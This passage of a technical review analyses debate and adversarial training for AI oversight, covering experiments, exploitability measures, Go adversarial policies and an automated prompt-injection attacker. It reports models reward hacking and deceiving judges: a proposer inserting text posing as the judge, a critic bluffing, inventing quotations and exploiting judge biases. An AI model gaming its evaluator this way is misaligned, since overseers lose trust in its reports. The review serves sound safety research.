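An opponent with zero regret always argues against the proposer's answer here, and the expected number of mistakes falls to at most 1.5.

Training must therefore keep both regrets small against an unknown judge, which is sometimes impossible. Lechner and colleagues construct another game in which opponents that minimize their worst-case regret can be wrong half the time, while cooperating debaters make at most one mistake. They suggest exploring cooperative training, but the cooperating debaters in their game already share the goal of finding the truth, which alignment training is supposed to instill. The learning algorithms they study also track every judge consistent with past verdicts, so the results don't show what gradient updates would learn.

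Wrong verdicts make learning harder still. If cooperating debaters would make up to $D$ mistakes with a perfect judge, $k$ wrong verdicts can cause a number of mistakes proportional to $kD$. For $k = 100$ and $D = 10$, that is on the order of 1,000. In ordinary online learning, where the learner sees a label after each prediction, the corresponding bound is about 140, ignoring constants. Buhl and colleagues expect random judging errors to average out over training. The bound of Lechner and colleagues doesn't refute that expectation, because it allows errors at the worst possible moments. It does mean that a low error rate in the judge doesn't guarantee a low error rate in the debaters.

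## What debate training runs have shown

Theorems about debate describe equilibria, but only training runs can show how gradient updates change real language models. Researchers did few such runs before 2026, because most of them prompted already trained models to argue and measured whether the debate helped a judge.

In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), Arnesen, Rein and Michael trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to defend assigned answers to questions about short stories. The judge could read only the passages that were quoted in the debate. Training had two rounds of self-play, each starting from the same initial model and using the data from every round so far. Debate training made the judge 4 percentage points more accurate, while training a lone advocate in the same way brought no improvement. Debates with a single turn,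 in which neither side could answer the other, helped the judge as much as longer ones, so refutation probably contributed little. Because the researchers assigned the sides, the experiment couldn't show whether debate teaches a model to choose true answers.

### One model in both roles

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, let the model choose its own answer. (RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which a language model's verdicts provide the reward.) The outer player, Alice, solves a competition mathematics problem, and the inner player, Bob, writes a critique of her solution. A judge reads both and gives eight independent verdicts on whether her final answer is correct. Alice's reward is the fraction of verdicts in her favor, and Bob gets the rest.

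Alice and Bob are the same Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model with different prompts, and both reason privately before they write. The judge is a smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, with frozen weights. It can solve about 67% of these problems itself, slightly more than Alice can at the start of training, but Alice soon overtakes it.

Kenton and colleagues compared debate with a baseline in which the judge sees only Alice's solution. They also trained Alice with true rewards from a program that checks her final answer, which gives a rough upper bound.

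| Source of Alice's reward | Runs | Peak accuracy on new problems (%) | Lower end of the 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 3 | 72.6 | 71.7 |
| Judge with Bob's critique | 4 | 74.7 | 73.7 |
| Answer checker | 1 | 77.3 | 75.9 |

Debate closed about 45% of the gap between the baseline and the ceiling. Kenton and colleagues calculate a 99.9% probability that debate's peak is higher than the baseline's, but they warn that this figure is too high because they treated several answers to the same question as independent.

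What happens after accuracy peaks matters more, because a developer without an answer key can't tell when the peak has passed and so needs training to be safe to continue. In the baseline, the judge's reward kept rising while accuracy fell. Alice learned to insert comments written as if by the judge or Bob, and about 90% of her solutions contained them by 30% of the way through training. The judge's written evaluations shrank from 3,000 words to 500. Under debate, accuracy leveled off about 40% of the way through training and stayed there, and the judge's verdicts remained about as informative as before.

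Debate also trained more slowly, because Kenton and colleagues cut the learning rate fourfold for stability and gave Alice only half of each batch. Slower training would delay reward hacking by itself, so a baseline with the same reductions would make a fairer comparison. Slower training less obviously explains the higher peak, although a lower learning rate can sometimes raise a peak.

### Whether Bob kept up with Alice

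The updates in this experiment were simultaneous. Each batch contained some debates that trained Alice and some that trained Bob, and gradients from both updated the same weights. The two roles had the same learning rate and an equal share of the data, so neither was deliberately trained faster.

Cutting a shared learning rate slows both roles equally, so the ratio of their speeds stays the same. It removes only the extra instability caused by large steps. In the earlier quadratic example, cutting the learning rate from 0.1 to 0.025 would lower the required speed ratio only from 3.33 to 3.08. Since the fourfold cut was enough to stabilize debate training, equal speeds alone probably did not cause the instability.

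A steady win rate doesn't show whether the players are still learning, since both may be improving at the same pace. Kenton and colleagues therefore used cross-play, matching each saved version of one player against versions of the other from the same point in training and from 5% of the run earlier and later. Later versions of Alice did better against a fixed Bob until about 40% of training, and later versions of Bob did better against a fixed Alice until about 25%. After those points, neither showed consistent improvement, and there were no clear cycles.

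Comparing nearby checkpoints can miss a cycle. In the cycling game $f = xy$, the inner player always moves $y$ to raise $f$ against the current $x$, so a slightly later $y$ nearly always does better against the same $x$. The outer player appears to improve in the same way, so a grid of nearby checkpoints would show both players improving throughout an endless cycle. Comparing $y$ with its value from half a cycle earlier reveals the cycle, because the older value does better during half of every cycle.

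Very fast cycles could also go undetected. If a cycle took 10% of the run, checkpoints 5% apart would be half a cycle apart, and their results would look inconsistent, much as they did late in this run. The stable accuracy makes a large cycle unlikely, but the grid alone can't rule one out.

The grid also doesn't measure how far Bob is from his best response. He stopped improving well before Alice did, which could mean that he had reached his best response or that he was stuck. Telling these apart would require a stronger critic than any in the grid.

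### Five estimator updates for every prover update

In prover-estimator debate, the estimator assigns probabilities to the prover's subclaims and, according to theory, should be allowed to adapt to the prover. Guan and Hou (2026) tried this in *When Debate Fails* with alternating updates, training the estimator in every iteration and the prover only in every fifth. They used reading-comprehension questions about long passages, first with two copies of a 1-billion-parameter Llama model and then with models of 3 and 8 billion parameters.

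Neither player learned reliably. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 0.6, and its Brier score (the average squared difference between its probabilities and the true answers) fluctuated throughout training. The prover's average reward stayed near or below zero, and its KL divergence from the original model hardly changed.

Guan and Hou attribute the failure to a structural mismatch between the game's incentives and learning by gradient updates, not just to a lack of scale. Such a mismatch is plausible, given how often gradient updates miss the solution in much simpler games, but this experiment provides little evidence for it.

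One reason is that the prover moved very little. It was updated once every five iterations, so a run of 100 iterations contains only 20 prover updates. Guan and Hou say that a frozen prover would probably have behaved much the same. The prover stayed too close to its starting point to have converged to a new strategy, although the paper's abstract reports that the agents converged to degenerate strategies.

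With the prover almost stationary, the estimator's best response was almost stationary too. Guan and Hou also trained the estimator directly on a stronger language model's labels of whether each subclaim was true, rather than on the game's rewards. Its task was therefore close to ordinary supervised learning on a fixed kind of data, yet it still failed. Neither falling behind a moving opponent nor a conflict between the players' incentives can explain this failure.

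Noisy labels and the models' difficulty with the long passages remain simpler explanations. In an example from the 3-billion-parameter run, the prover's subclaims were only loosely related to the claim they were supposed to support, and the estimator gave each one a probability near 0.5. The 8-billion-parameter run was no better, but it covered only 120 iterations, or about 24 prover updates, which took four days.

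Guan and Hou list small models, shallow debates and unreliable labels among their limitations, and say that their result does not refute the protocol. They sensibly propose that future tests first make the labels reliable, then train the estimator on a fixed set of subclaims, and only then let both players learn. If training failed only at the last stage, that would be real evidence of a mismatch.

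Their Brier score at least tracks the estimator's own loss, which few debate experiments report. But it doesn't show how far the estimator is from the best response, because nobody knows how low the score could go with such noisy labels.

### A nested search over critiques

In 2026, the research group Arcadia Alignment avoided the tracking problem by approximating debate training with a nested search over a fixed set of samples, without updating any weights. For each question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions and 50 critiques of each solution. In debates with a third turn, it also wrote 20 rebuttals to each critique. A weaker model, Qwen3.6-35B, read each debate and estimated the probability that the solution was correct.

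The search works from the inside out. For each solution, it finds the score that a critic would leave it with by choosing the most damaging of $m$ random critiques. It then picks the best of $n$ random solutions according to those scores. Increasing $m$ strengthens the critic, and increasing $n$ strengthens the proposer. No simulated debates are necessary for this, because the selection probabilities have an exact formula. If a pool contains $N$ items and rank $N$ is the best, then best-of-$n$ selects the item of rank $r$ with probability

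$$\left(\frac{r}{N}\right)^n - \left(\frac{r-1}{N}\right)^n.$$

For $N = 50$ and $n = 10$, the best item has an 18% chance of selection, compared with 2% for a random choice.

This design gives researchers unusual control over the inner player, the critic. The critic responds afresh to every solution, so it can't be outdated, and researchers know exactly how far it is from the best critique in the pool. But the pool contains only critiques that the original model is fairly likely to write. A better critique that the model writes once in 10,000 attempts would almost certainly be missing.

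The experiment covered 28 questions drawn from programming problems, visual puzzles and formal proofs. The researchers chose questions that Sonnet answered correctly between 5% and 60% of the time. Each question required about 52,500 calls to the model and cost roughly $500.

Without a critic, stronger selection of solutions raised accuracy by about 20 points on the puzzles. On the programming problems it lowered accuracy, because the search found wrong solutions that the judge rated highly. Adding an unoptimized critic, which gave one random critique, corrected this. Using the best of 10 critiques instead made no measurable difference to accuracy on any of the three sources. The same general trends appeared on 30 randomly chosen questions.

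Arcadia Alignment rightly treats this result as inconclusive. Stronger selection concentrates the estimate on a few critiques, which makes it noisier where a benefit would be largest. The questions may also have been too easy, because in some cases an ordinary critic already brought accuracy close to its limit. On five of the ten programming problems, a stronger critic helped, apparently because it was more likely to find an input on which the program failed. On another problem, where even the best critics could find no such input, strengthening the critic did harm.

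A follow-up analysis compared two ways of using extra critiques. Averaging the judge's scores over many ordinary critiques improved accuracy a lot, while selecting the most damaging critique added little, except on programming problems with rebuttals. Much of the benefit of a critic in this experiment may therefore come from having the judge score each solution several times.

One published example shows that a more persuasive critique isn't always more accurate. A program used an incorrect formula for the average number of steps that a random walk needs to visit every point of a tree. Two critiques tested the formula on a tree with a center and two leaves, for which it gives 6. The weaker critique calculated the true answer as 6 and concluded that the formula happened to match. The stronger one gave the true answer as 4, and the judge's estimated probability that the program was correct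 fell from 59% to zero. The true answer is 5, since the walk takes one step to the first leaf and an average of four more to reach the other. The judge was right to reject the program but relied on a wrong calculation.

### Whether critics need training

The null result from the nested search seems to conflict with Kenton and colleagues' claim that training Bob together with Alice is essential. Their evidence is that debates with frozen critics did no better than the baseline, and sometimes did worse. They describe these experiments as preliminary and give no figures. The frozen critics were also separate models reached through an API, so they may have differed from the trained Bob in other ways besides being frozen. A frozen copy of the original Bob would be a cleaner control.

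*RLAC* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives a more detailed comparison, though it does not use debate. It trains a generator against a critic that points to one likely error in each output, such as a false statement in a biography or an input on which a program fails. An external validator then checks that point. The critic wins if the error is real, and otherwise the generator wins. The two models learned in alternating rounds, except in one variant where the critic stayed frozen.

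The frozen critic became outdated, as theory predicts. In the programming experiment, the share of its proposed tests that exposed a real error fell from 42.3% to 33.9% over three rounds, while the trained critic's share stayed above 39%. The effect on the generator was small. On HumanEval, a standard benchmark of 164 problems, it solved 93.3% with the trained critic and 92.1% with the frozen one, a difference of two problems.

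The biographies give a more informative comparison. These results are averages for eight-sentence biographies by a 4-billion-parameter model.

| Training | Correct facts | Incorrect facts | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.6 | 12.1 | 0.619 |
| Frozen critic | 17.8 | 3.8 | 0.825 |
| Trained critic | 21.6 | 4.8 | 0.817 |
| Trained critic, random validator labels | 19.8 | 12.8 | 0.607 |

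The generator's share of correct facts was slightly higher with the frozen critic than with the trained one, but with the frozen critic it had learned to state fewer facts, which gave the critic less to attack. With the trained critic, the generator removed most of its errors and stated more correct facts than before. When random labels replaced the validator's verdicts, training the critic didn't help, and the generator ended up slightly worse than it had started.

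How far the policy moves during training probably explains much of the disagreement. A frozen critic becomes outdated only if the policy changes enough to need new criticisms. Choosing the best of 20 solutions moves a policy by a KL divergence of at most $\log 20 - 19/20$, or about 2. In experiments by Wolf and colleagues, the worst failures against a frozen reward model occurred at divergences above about 200. The comparison is rough, because reinforcement learning usually moves a policy further than best-of-$n$ selection does for the same gain in reward. On programming problems, the nested search moved the policy far enough to exploit the judge alone, but it may have stopped well before the point at which a fixed critic fails.

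The nested search also treats each question separately. A trained policy can learn one trick that works on every question, such as posing as the judge, and a frozen critic cannot learn to answer it. Arcadia Alignment names this as a limitation of its method.

These results are compatible with Paulus and colleagues' finding that, in safety training, an attacker that had learned only the output format provided most of the benefit. An ordinary critic may be enough for short training runs. Longer runs probably need a critic that adapts, but the evidence for this in debate itself is mainly Kenton and colleagues' preliminary experiments. Critics in debate can also win without finding a real error, which the critic in RLAC could not do.

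### Critics that win by fooling the judge

When Bob could write critiques of any length, he quickly learned to win almost every debate by exploiting the judge's preference for long answers. Brown-Cohen and Kenton report, in a post with the same title as the paper, that Alice's accuracy then collapsed. A limit of 50, 100 or 150 words, with a penalty for exceeding it, prevented this.

Bob was closer to his best response without the limit, because his only objective was to win. The problem was in the judge. A simplified example shows how a better critic can then make oversight worse. Suppose pointing out a real flaw persuades the judge to reject a wrong answer 80% of the time. Bob can also bluff, which persuades the judge equally often whether the answer is right or wrong. A poorly trained Bob reports real flaws and concedes when he finds none, while a best-responding Bob uses whichever tactic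 is more likely to win.

| Bob's behavior | Correct answers that win (%) | Wrong answers that win (%) | Alice's advantage from being right (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports only real flaws | 100 | 20 | 80 |
| Best response, bluffs work 30% of the time | 70 | 20 | 50 |
| Best response, bluffs work 80% of the time | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| Best response, bluffs work 95% of the time | 5 | 5 | 0 |

As Bob approaches his best response, his tracking error shrinks and his win rate rises, but Alice's incentive to answer correctly weakens, and in the last two rows it disappears. Her value function then accurately measures how she fares against the strongest opponent, but it no longer depends on whether her answers are true. Giving Bob more steps or a higher learning rate would only bring the players to this point sooner.

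A word limit helps by changing the payoffs. If it cut the success rate of bluffs from 95% to 30% and of real criticism from 80% to 70%, correct answers would win 70% of the time and wrong ones 30%, so Alice's advantage from being right would be 40 percentage points instead of zero. But some flaws take more than 150 words to explain, and Brown-Cohen and Kenton acknowledge that the limit may keep Bob from making substantive criticisms and so let subtle errors through.

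They also point out that Bob benefits from moving second, since he can adapt his critique to Alice's solution while she has to prepare for any critique. They accept that he may lie, because a developer would deploy only Alice's first answer and discard the rest of the debate. That is reasonable as long as his lies don't remove her incentive to be right. But even with the word limits, Bob used capital letters and demanded that the judge reject her "catastrophic" errors. One of his prompts told him to confirm correct solutions, and early in training he often did. By the end he rarely conceded, whichever prompt he received, because conceding earned him no reward.

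The judge can become much less accurate before Alice stops improving. Kenton and colleagues contrast their work with a concurrent experiment on easier mathematics problems, which also updated one model in both roles simultaneously. The model's proposals became more accurate during training, but the critic learned to attack every solution in harsh language, and the judge rejected a growing share of correct answers. When the critic had two turns, it learned to agree with the solution in the first and condemn it in the second, after the proposer's last chance to reply. The experiment had no control with a fixed critic and did not measure how far the critic was from its best response.

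Accuracy can rise under such a judge because reinforcement learning responds to differences in reward. If bluffs defeat 90% of correct answers and 98% of wrong ones, a correct answer still makes Alice five times as likely to win. The signal is weak because most of her attempts get no reward, but it still favors correct answers. Rising accuracy is therefore poor evidence that the critic is honest or the judge reliable. Without an answer key, a developer would see only that the proposer was losing more often, which could equally mean that the critic was finding more real flaws.

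Kenton and colleagues saw a similar pattern when they weakened their judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting its verdicts to 50 words. Bob then relied mainly on bluffs, including invented quotations from Alice's solution. Letting Alice write a rebuttal kept the judge accurate for longer and brought Alice's accuracy nearly back to its level with the ordinary judge. In preliminary tests with the ordinary judge, a rebuttal didn't help. Rebuttals seem to help most when there are successful bluffs to expose, although Alice also used hers to accuse Bob in capital letters.

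Bob had abilities that the debate did not use. In a separate experiment, Kenton and colleagues froze Alice and trained Bob with the true answers. He learned reasonably well when they rewarded him for classifying her solutions as correct or incorrect, but improved only slowly when they rewarded him for persuading the judge of the correct verdict. They suspect that the judge was too hard to persuade or its verdicts too noisy. The experiment does not measure how far Bob was from a best response in debate, because neither reward was the one he received there and Alice was not the version that debate had produced. But it suggests that the judge limited how much his critiques could help more than his mathematical ability did.

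Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, found a similar limit without any training. They tested five pairs of stronger debaters and weaker judges on programming problems and visual puzzles. A critic made the judge's verdicts clearly more accurate in three pairs, where the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's claims. The critic had no measurable effect in the other two pairs, where it was no better than the judge at this and the judge checked much less often after hearing from the critic, treating its opinion as evidence in itself. A single critique provided nearly all of the benefit.

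Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, and Elasky and colleagues can't fully separate these two conditions from general ability. A developer could check both conditions before training, but training may change them. In Kenton and colleagues' experiments with the weakened judge, its verdicts became shorter during training, with or without a critic. A judge that checks claims carefully at the start may therefore not keep doing so against debaters that have learned what persuades it.

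## Testing whether the opponent has fallen behind

In a zero-sum problem, the outer player's loss against any one opponent is at most its worst-case loss:

$$f(x,y) \;\le\; \max_{y'} f(x,y') = F(x) \quad\text{for every } y.$$

A safety claim needs an upper bound on $F(x)$, but the training loss is only a lower bound. Sampling noise can push a single measurement above $F(x)$. A lagging opponent, however, can only make the outer player look better than it is. (Outside zero-sum problems the error can go either way, because an inner player that lowers its own loss may help or harm the outer player.)

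Outer training makes the understatement worse. The recorded loss is $F(x)$ minus the exploitability, so with $y$ fixed the outer player can reduce it by lowering $F(x)$ or by becoming more exploitable, and the gradient step doesn't separate the two. For example, a debater gains as much from a false answer that its opponent can't yet refute as from a true one. Choosing the checkpoint with the lowest recorded loss introduces the same bias. If 20 checkpoints have the same worst-case loss, this rule picks the one whose weaknesses the current opponent exploits least.

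### Exploitability and the duality gap

This exploitability, $F(x) - f(x,y)$, depends on the current opponent. Game researchers usually measure from the value of the game instead, as Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020), in *Approximate Exploitability*, do. If $v^*$ is the loss that optimal play by both sides produces, the outer player falls short by $F(x) - v^*$ and the inner player by $v^* - \min_{x'} f(x',y)$. Adding the two cancels the unknown $v^*$ and gives the duality gap:

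$$\mathrm{DG}(x,y) = \max_{y'} f(x,y') - \min_{x'} f(x',y).$$

The gap is never negative and is zero at a Nash equilibrium. Half the gap is the amount a best-responding opponent wins against each player, averaged over the two.

The gap can mislead an overseer who will deploy only $x$. In the earlier example $f = \sin(x+y)$, the gap is 2 at every pair, even though no choice of $x$ is better than any other. The worst-case loss $F(x)$ is more useful to this overseer. *A domain agnostic measure for monitoring and evaluating GANs* (2018) reports both measures. Its estimate of $F(x)$ works for any generator that researchers can sample from, however they trained it.

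*On Duality Gap as a Measure for Monitoring GAN Training* (2020) points out that calculating the duality gap exactly is NP-hard for neural networks. Researchers therefore train a separate opponent $y'$ and record $f(x,y')$, which is another lower bound on $F(x)$. The 2018 method trains the GAN on one part of the data, finds the worst opponent on a second part, and scores that opponent on a third, so an opponent that merely fits one sample doesn't count as an exploit.

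A search that starts from the trained opponent can stall immediately. *On Characterizing GAN Convergence Through Proximal Duality Gap* (2021) attributes this to vanishing gradients and notes that perturbing the parameters first helps. For example, in the earlier function $f = x^2 + 2xy + 0.5y^2$ with $x$ frozen at 0, the inner gradient is $y$, so an opponent at $y = 0$ never moves and the measured exploitability is zero. If the opponent starts at $y = 0.01$ instead, with a learning rate of 0.1, $y$ grows by 10% per step and passes 1 after 49 steps.

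### Rock-paper-scissors checkpoints

Suppose a model learns rock-paper-scissors by playing copies of itself, and a developer saves four checkpoints. Each checkpoint plays its favorite move 80% of the time and each of the other two 10% of the time. The favorites are rock, paper, scissors and then rock again. A win counts as 1 and a draw as a half.

| Score of row against column (%) | 1 (rock) | 2 (paper) | 3 (scissors) | 4 (rock) |
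|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint 1 | 50 | 25.5 | 74.5 | 50 |
| Checkpoint 2 | 74.5 | 50 | 25.5 | 74.5 |
| Checkpoint 3 | 25.5 | 74.5 | 50 | 25.5 |
| Checkpoint 4 | 50 | 25.5 | 74.5 | 50 |
| Always paper | 85 | 50 | 15 | 85 |

The self-play score is 50% throughout, because any strategy scores 50% against itself. As in the cycling game $f = xy$, comparing neighboring checkpoints doesn't reveal the cycle, because each scores 74.5% against the one before. Checkpoint 3 scores only 25.5% against checkpoint 1, which does reveal the cycle, but comparing checkpoints three apart misses it again. A developer therefore needs to compare checkpoints at several distances.

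The problem is worse than even the full grid shows. A new opponent trained against checkpoint 4 would learn to play paper every time and score 85%, about ten points more than any saved checkpoint.

A strong opponent isn't necessarily a good test either. A player that chooses all three moves equally often is unbeatable, but it scores only 50% against checkpoint 4. Timbers and colleagues measured the same effect in Leduc poker, a small version of poker. A nearly optimal player won only 30% of what could be won from a weak agent, while an opponent trained to exploit that agent won 93%.

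### Four ways to look for a better opponent

| Test | What a success proves | What a failure leaves open | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze the outer player and keep training its opponent | The opponent had not reached its best response | The opponent may be stuck, or may share the outer player's blind spots | One more inner run |
| Train a new opponent from scratch | Someone without the training history can find a weakness | The new opponent may have won too rarely to learn | A full inner run for each random seed |
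| Give the opponent more compute or true labels | The usual opponent misses a weakness that exists | The search method may miss it at any budget | Compute, or labels that may not exist for hard questions |
| Play distant checkpoints against each other | If an older opponent does better, the current one is not a best response | Training may never have produced the dangerous opponent | Only the games, with 400 pairings for 20 checkpoints per side |

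The developer of the Go program KataGo added positions from a known attack to its training data. The original attacker never beat the defended program, but Tseng and colleagues exposed a weakness by fine-tuning the attacker against it. The fine-tuning raised the attacker's win rate to 92% and used 8% as much computation as the defense.

Training an attacker from scratch is harder, because a random network loses almost every game and has little to learn from. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, solved this by first training their attacker against earlier KataGo checkpoints and versions with less search. Their first attacker, trained with 0.13% of the compute used to train KataGo, won 99.9% of games against the network without search by tricking it into passing too early. Fixing one exploit lowers the worst-case loss only to the level of the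 next. When the team blocked the passing trick and repeated the procedure, the new attacker exploited an unrelated weakness and won more than 97% of games against KataGo at superhuman settings.

Both attackers beat KataGo but lose to amateur players, so they did not win by being better at Go. Since KataGo beats even professionals, these results form a rock-paper-scissors cycle that includes a superhuman player.

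Results need more careful interpretation when the opponent has extra information. In *GPT-Red*, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) trained OpenAI's automated attacker to write prompt injections, which are malicious instructions hidden in the emails, files or web pages that an AI agent reads. The attacker can test drafts on the defender and sometimes sees the defender's full response and token probabilities. The finished attack is still ordinary text that anyone could send, so a success counts fully against the defender. True labels are different because a critic can learn from them to detect wrong solutions and still struggle to convince the judge, as Kenton and colleagues found.

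Encouragingly, GPT-Red's later attackers did better in cross-play than its earlier ones against almost every saved defender, so they had not forgotten how to beat old opponents. An attacker trained against a single fixed defender did well mainly against that defender. Still, good cross-play results can't rule out that an untested opponent would win, as Tseng and colleagues' newly trained attacker showed in Go.

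### Searches that fail for the wrong reason

In chess, Timbers and colleagues trained exploiters against their own version of AlphaZero. They found one that beat an early checkpoint, after 50,000 batches, but none that beat the checkpoints from 100,000 batches onwards. The chess agent was still far from unbeatable, since it couldn't beat the stronger settings of Stockfish, a standard chess program. They think the later searches failed because the exploiter never won, so training had no wins to reinforce.

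They also tested their method on poker strategies whose exploitability they could calculate exactly. The method found 99% of the available winnings against a random player but only 69% against one that always calls. A simple poker heuristic found 65% against the first and 99% against the second. Developers can similarly plant a known weakness in a copy of their model and check whether the search finds it. Using several methods also helps, because each may miss what another finds.

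In the nine-round Go experiment, three intermediate defenders seemed unusually robust because their own attackers did poorly against them. The last attacker beat all three, even when they used a lot of search. Tseng and colleagues concluded that the earlier attackers had gotten stuck in local minima.

An exploiter can also fail to explore in the same way as its target. In *FootsiesGym*, McDonald, Tsang and Kerr (2026) trained players for a simple fighting game. One special attack requires holding a button for 15 consecutive steps, and random play performs it about once in 100,000 attempts. The players almost never learned it. The exploiters used the same learning algorithm and settings as one group of players, so they probably missed any weakness that only this attack exposes.

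In small games, it is possible to measure how large a gain a failed search for a better opponent could have missed. *Do Language Models Mix?* (2026) had language models play an uneven version of matching pennies, in which one player wants the two choices to match and the other wants them to differ. It used half of each model's replies to find the opponent's best choice and the other half to score that choice. Opponents gained between 16% and 56% of their equilibrium payoff, depending on the model. When the models could use a randomizer, the opponent fitted to Claude Haiku 5.5 gained nothing, but the data were compatible with a gain of up to 14% for an opponent that knew the model's exact probabilities.

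A small gradient at the end of a search gives an upper bound only if the inner problem is strongly concave, which it usually isn't for a neural network. With curvature of at least $\mu$,

$$F(x) - f(x,y) \;\le\; \frac{\|\nabla_y f(x,y)\|^2}{2\mu}.$$

A gradient of size 0.01 limits the exploitability to 0.00005 when $\mu = 1$, but only to 50 when $\mu = 10^{-6}$.

### Keeping the opponent up to date

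The simplest remedies are to give the inner player more steps and to slow the outer player. They work in rock-paper-scissors, where an outer player that takes small steps against a best-responding opponent moves towards balanced play. Extragradient steps also damp cycles in such games. None of these helps an opponent that is stuck or never tries the winning reply. Tseng and colleagues used 18 times as much computation on attackers as on defenders over their nine rounds, and the final defender was still exploitable.

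The opponent may also need a head start. *Learning to Attack and Defend* (Bullwinkel, Kim et al., 2026) trains a language-model attacker on its own before alternating updates begin, to keep the defender from dominating. The paper found that removing a model's safety training doesn't automatically make it a good attacker, so the attacker needs practice against real defenders. The attacks still became less varied during training, and two techniques meant to prevent this did not work.

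GPT-Red provides good evidence for training the attacker alongside the defender. In a controlled experiment, defenders trained against a learning attacker became more robust on unfamiliar tests than those trained against a frozen one, even when the frozen attacker could refine its drafts by querying the defender.

#### Pools of past opponents

Fictitious self-play trains a player against a uniform mixture of all its earlier versions. This discourages cycling, because a strategy that beats only the latest opponent does badly against the mixture. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) notes that this method can waste many games on opponents that are far too weak. Prioritized fictitious self-play instead chooses a past opponent $C$ with probability proportional to $h(p_C)$, where $p_C$ is the current player's win rate against $C$. With $h(p) = 1-p$ and two past opponents, a player that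 beats one 90% of the time and the other 50% of the time would play the stronger one in 83% of its games.

The evidence for pools is mixed. In the fighting game, McDonald and colleagues compared prioritized self-play with two versions of PPO, a standard policy-gradient method, and with EMAgnet, which keeps a policy close to a running average of its own weights. They trained five players with each method and three exploiters against each player. The pool-trained players had a positive average score against those from every other method, but they weren't significantly less exploitable than the PPO players. EMAgnet beat both PPO versions head to head but was the most consistently exploited. Win rate was therefore a poor basis for choosing a method, although none of the methods was carefully tuned.

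Training against a pool of saved checkpoints can also slow learning. In the card game Big 2, players trained this way won 40.6% of games against the strongest scripted opponent, compared with 43.5% for players trained against their own current policy. *Self-Play Reinforcement Learning under Imperfect Information in Big 2* (2026) suggests that training against old checkpoints uses up time on mistakes the player can already beat. But scripted opponents don't adapt, so this comparison doesn't test whether the pool made players less exploitable.

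A pool of defenders can keep an attacker from specializing too narrowly. Wallace and colleagues found that an attacker facing a single defender often settled on one narrow class of attacks, while an attacker facing many learned to probe for each one's weaknesses. In a test with nine frozen defenders, attacks that worked on one did not always work on the others.

Researchers can credit a pool with an improvement only if they compare it with a setup in which both sides learn without a pool. *Peer Pressure* (2026), on code security, and *CoER* (2026), on prompt injection, both include this control. *Peer Pressure* also freezes each side in turn, which helps separate the effect of a varied pool from the effect of an adapting opponent.

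#### Fictitious play and response oracles

The original fictitious play algorithm computes an exact best response to the average of all earlier strategies, then adds it to that average. Double oracle also collects best responses, but computes each one against an equilibrium of the game restricted to the strategies found so far. In rock-paper-scissors, if it starts with rock, it first adds paper. Paper is the equilibrium of the game with only those two moves, so it adds scissors next. The equilibrium of the full game plays each move equally often, and the algorithm stops there. Policy-space response oracles (PSRO) use reinforcement learning to approximate each best response.

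These methods have convergence guarantees when the best responses are exact, but computing each best response requires solving a complete reinforcement-learning problem. Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025), in *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*, tested the neural versions on five games small enough for exact exploitability calculations, which took 30 to 90 seconds each. Over 7,000 training runs, neural fictitious play and PSRO did not outperform well-tuned policy gradients. PSRO found exact equilibria of one game, but only in some runs.

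That is strong evidence that population methods don't guarantee low exploitability in practice. It doesn't show that they never help, because four of the five games were similar, each run lasted only 10 million steps, and the study included only the original version of each population method. The policy-gradient methods also needed a larger reward for varied play than usual. This reward adds curvature to the game, so their success doesn't show that plain self-play works.

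*ApproxED* (2023) avoids a growing population by training models that predict best responses and using them to minimize an estimate of exploitability directly. It outperformed earlier methods on several small games, but the accuracy of its estimate depends on how good the learned responses are.

#### Restarts

A restarted opponent may find weaknesses that its predecessor had stopped looking for. Tseng and colleagues restarted an attacker from an early checkpoint that had not yet learned the usual attack on KataGo. It found a different exploit, in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones. The attacker won 91% of games when KataGo used 512 simulations per move, but the exploit was less effective when KataGo searched more. Restarted opponents therefore add useful variety when used alongside older ones.

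For language models, the evidence best supports combining a trained attacker with varied defenders, data from old opponents and occasional restarts. More elaborate population algorithms have not yet shown enough advantage to justify using them.

### What an overseer may claim

| Evidence | Claim it supports |
|---|---|
| Stable training curves | The model currently performs steadily against its training opponent |
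| Good results against distant checkpoints | It also withstands the opponents that training has produced so far |
| Continued training of the opponent finds nothing | This opponent is unlikely to improve with the same method and budget |
| Several new opponents fail, and the same search finds planted weaknesses | Attackers with similar methods and budgets are unlikely to find a serious weakness |
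| A stronger opponent fails, with more compute, more information and different methods | Finding a serious weakness probably takes more than this search had |
| Exhaustive calculation or proof | The worst-case loss is below a stated limit for the permitted attacks |

Training metrics can look perfect while attacks keep succeeding. In *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026), a defender learned from pairs of good and bad responses while an attacker adapted to it. In rounds 8 to 12, the updated defender passed the check on its training pairs every time, meaning it favored the good response more strongly than the original model did. Yet in later iterations, 57% to 65% of training attacks succeeded, about the same as the 51% to 67% against a defender that was never updated. The experiment had only one run per condition. Its defender updates were also very short,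 so longer training might have reduced the attacks' success rate.

OpenAI's results for GPT-5.6 support a stronger but still limited claim. GPT-Red trained with about as much compute as the reinforcement-learning stage of a recent production model, and it found more successful attacks than human testers in a comparison on GPT-5.1. In the same kind of test, fewer than 4% of its attempts against GPT-5.6 succeeded. But GPT-Red had trained only against models up to GPT-5.5, and GPT-5.6 had then trained on GPT-Red's attacks. GPT-Red could adapt within each attempt by querying GPT-5.6, but its weights had not been updated through training against that model. Retraining GPT-Red against a frozen GPT-5.6 would better test how far the attacker had fallen behind.

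The result also depends on which attacks are used. Wallace and colleagues kept several sets of especially strong attacks and unfamiliar tasks out of training, and GPT-5.6 resisted between just over 50% and 89% of attacks, depending on the set. Some of the failures reflect noisy labels, but with a range this wide, a claim should specify the attacks as well as the success rate.

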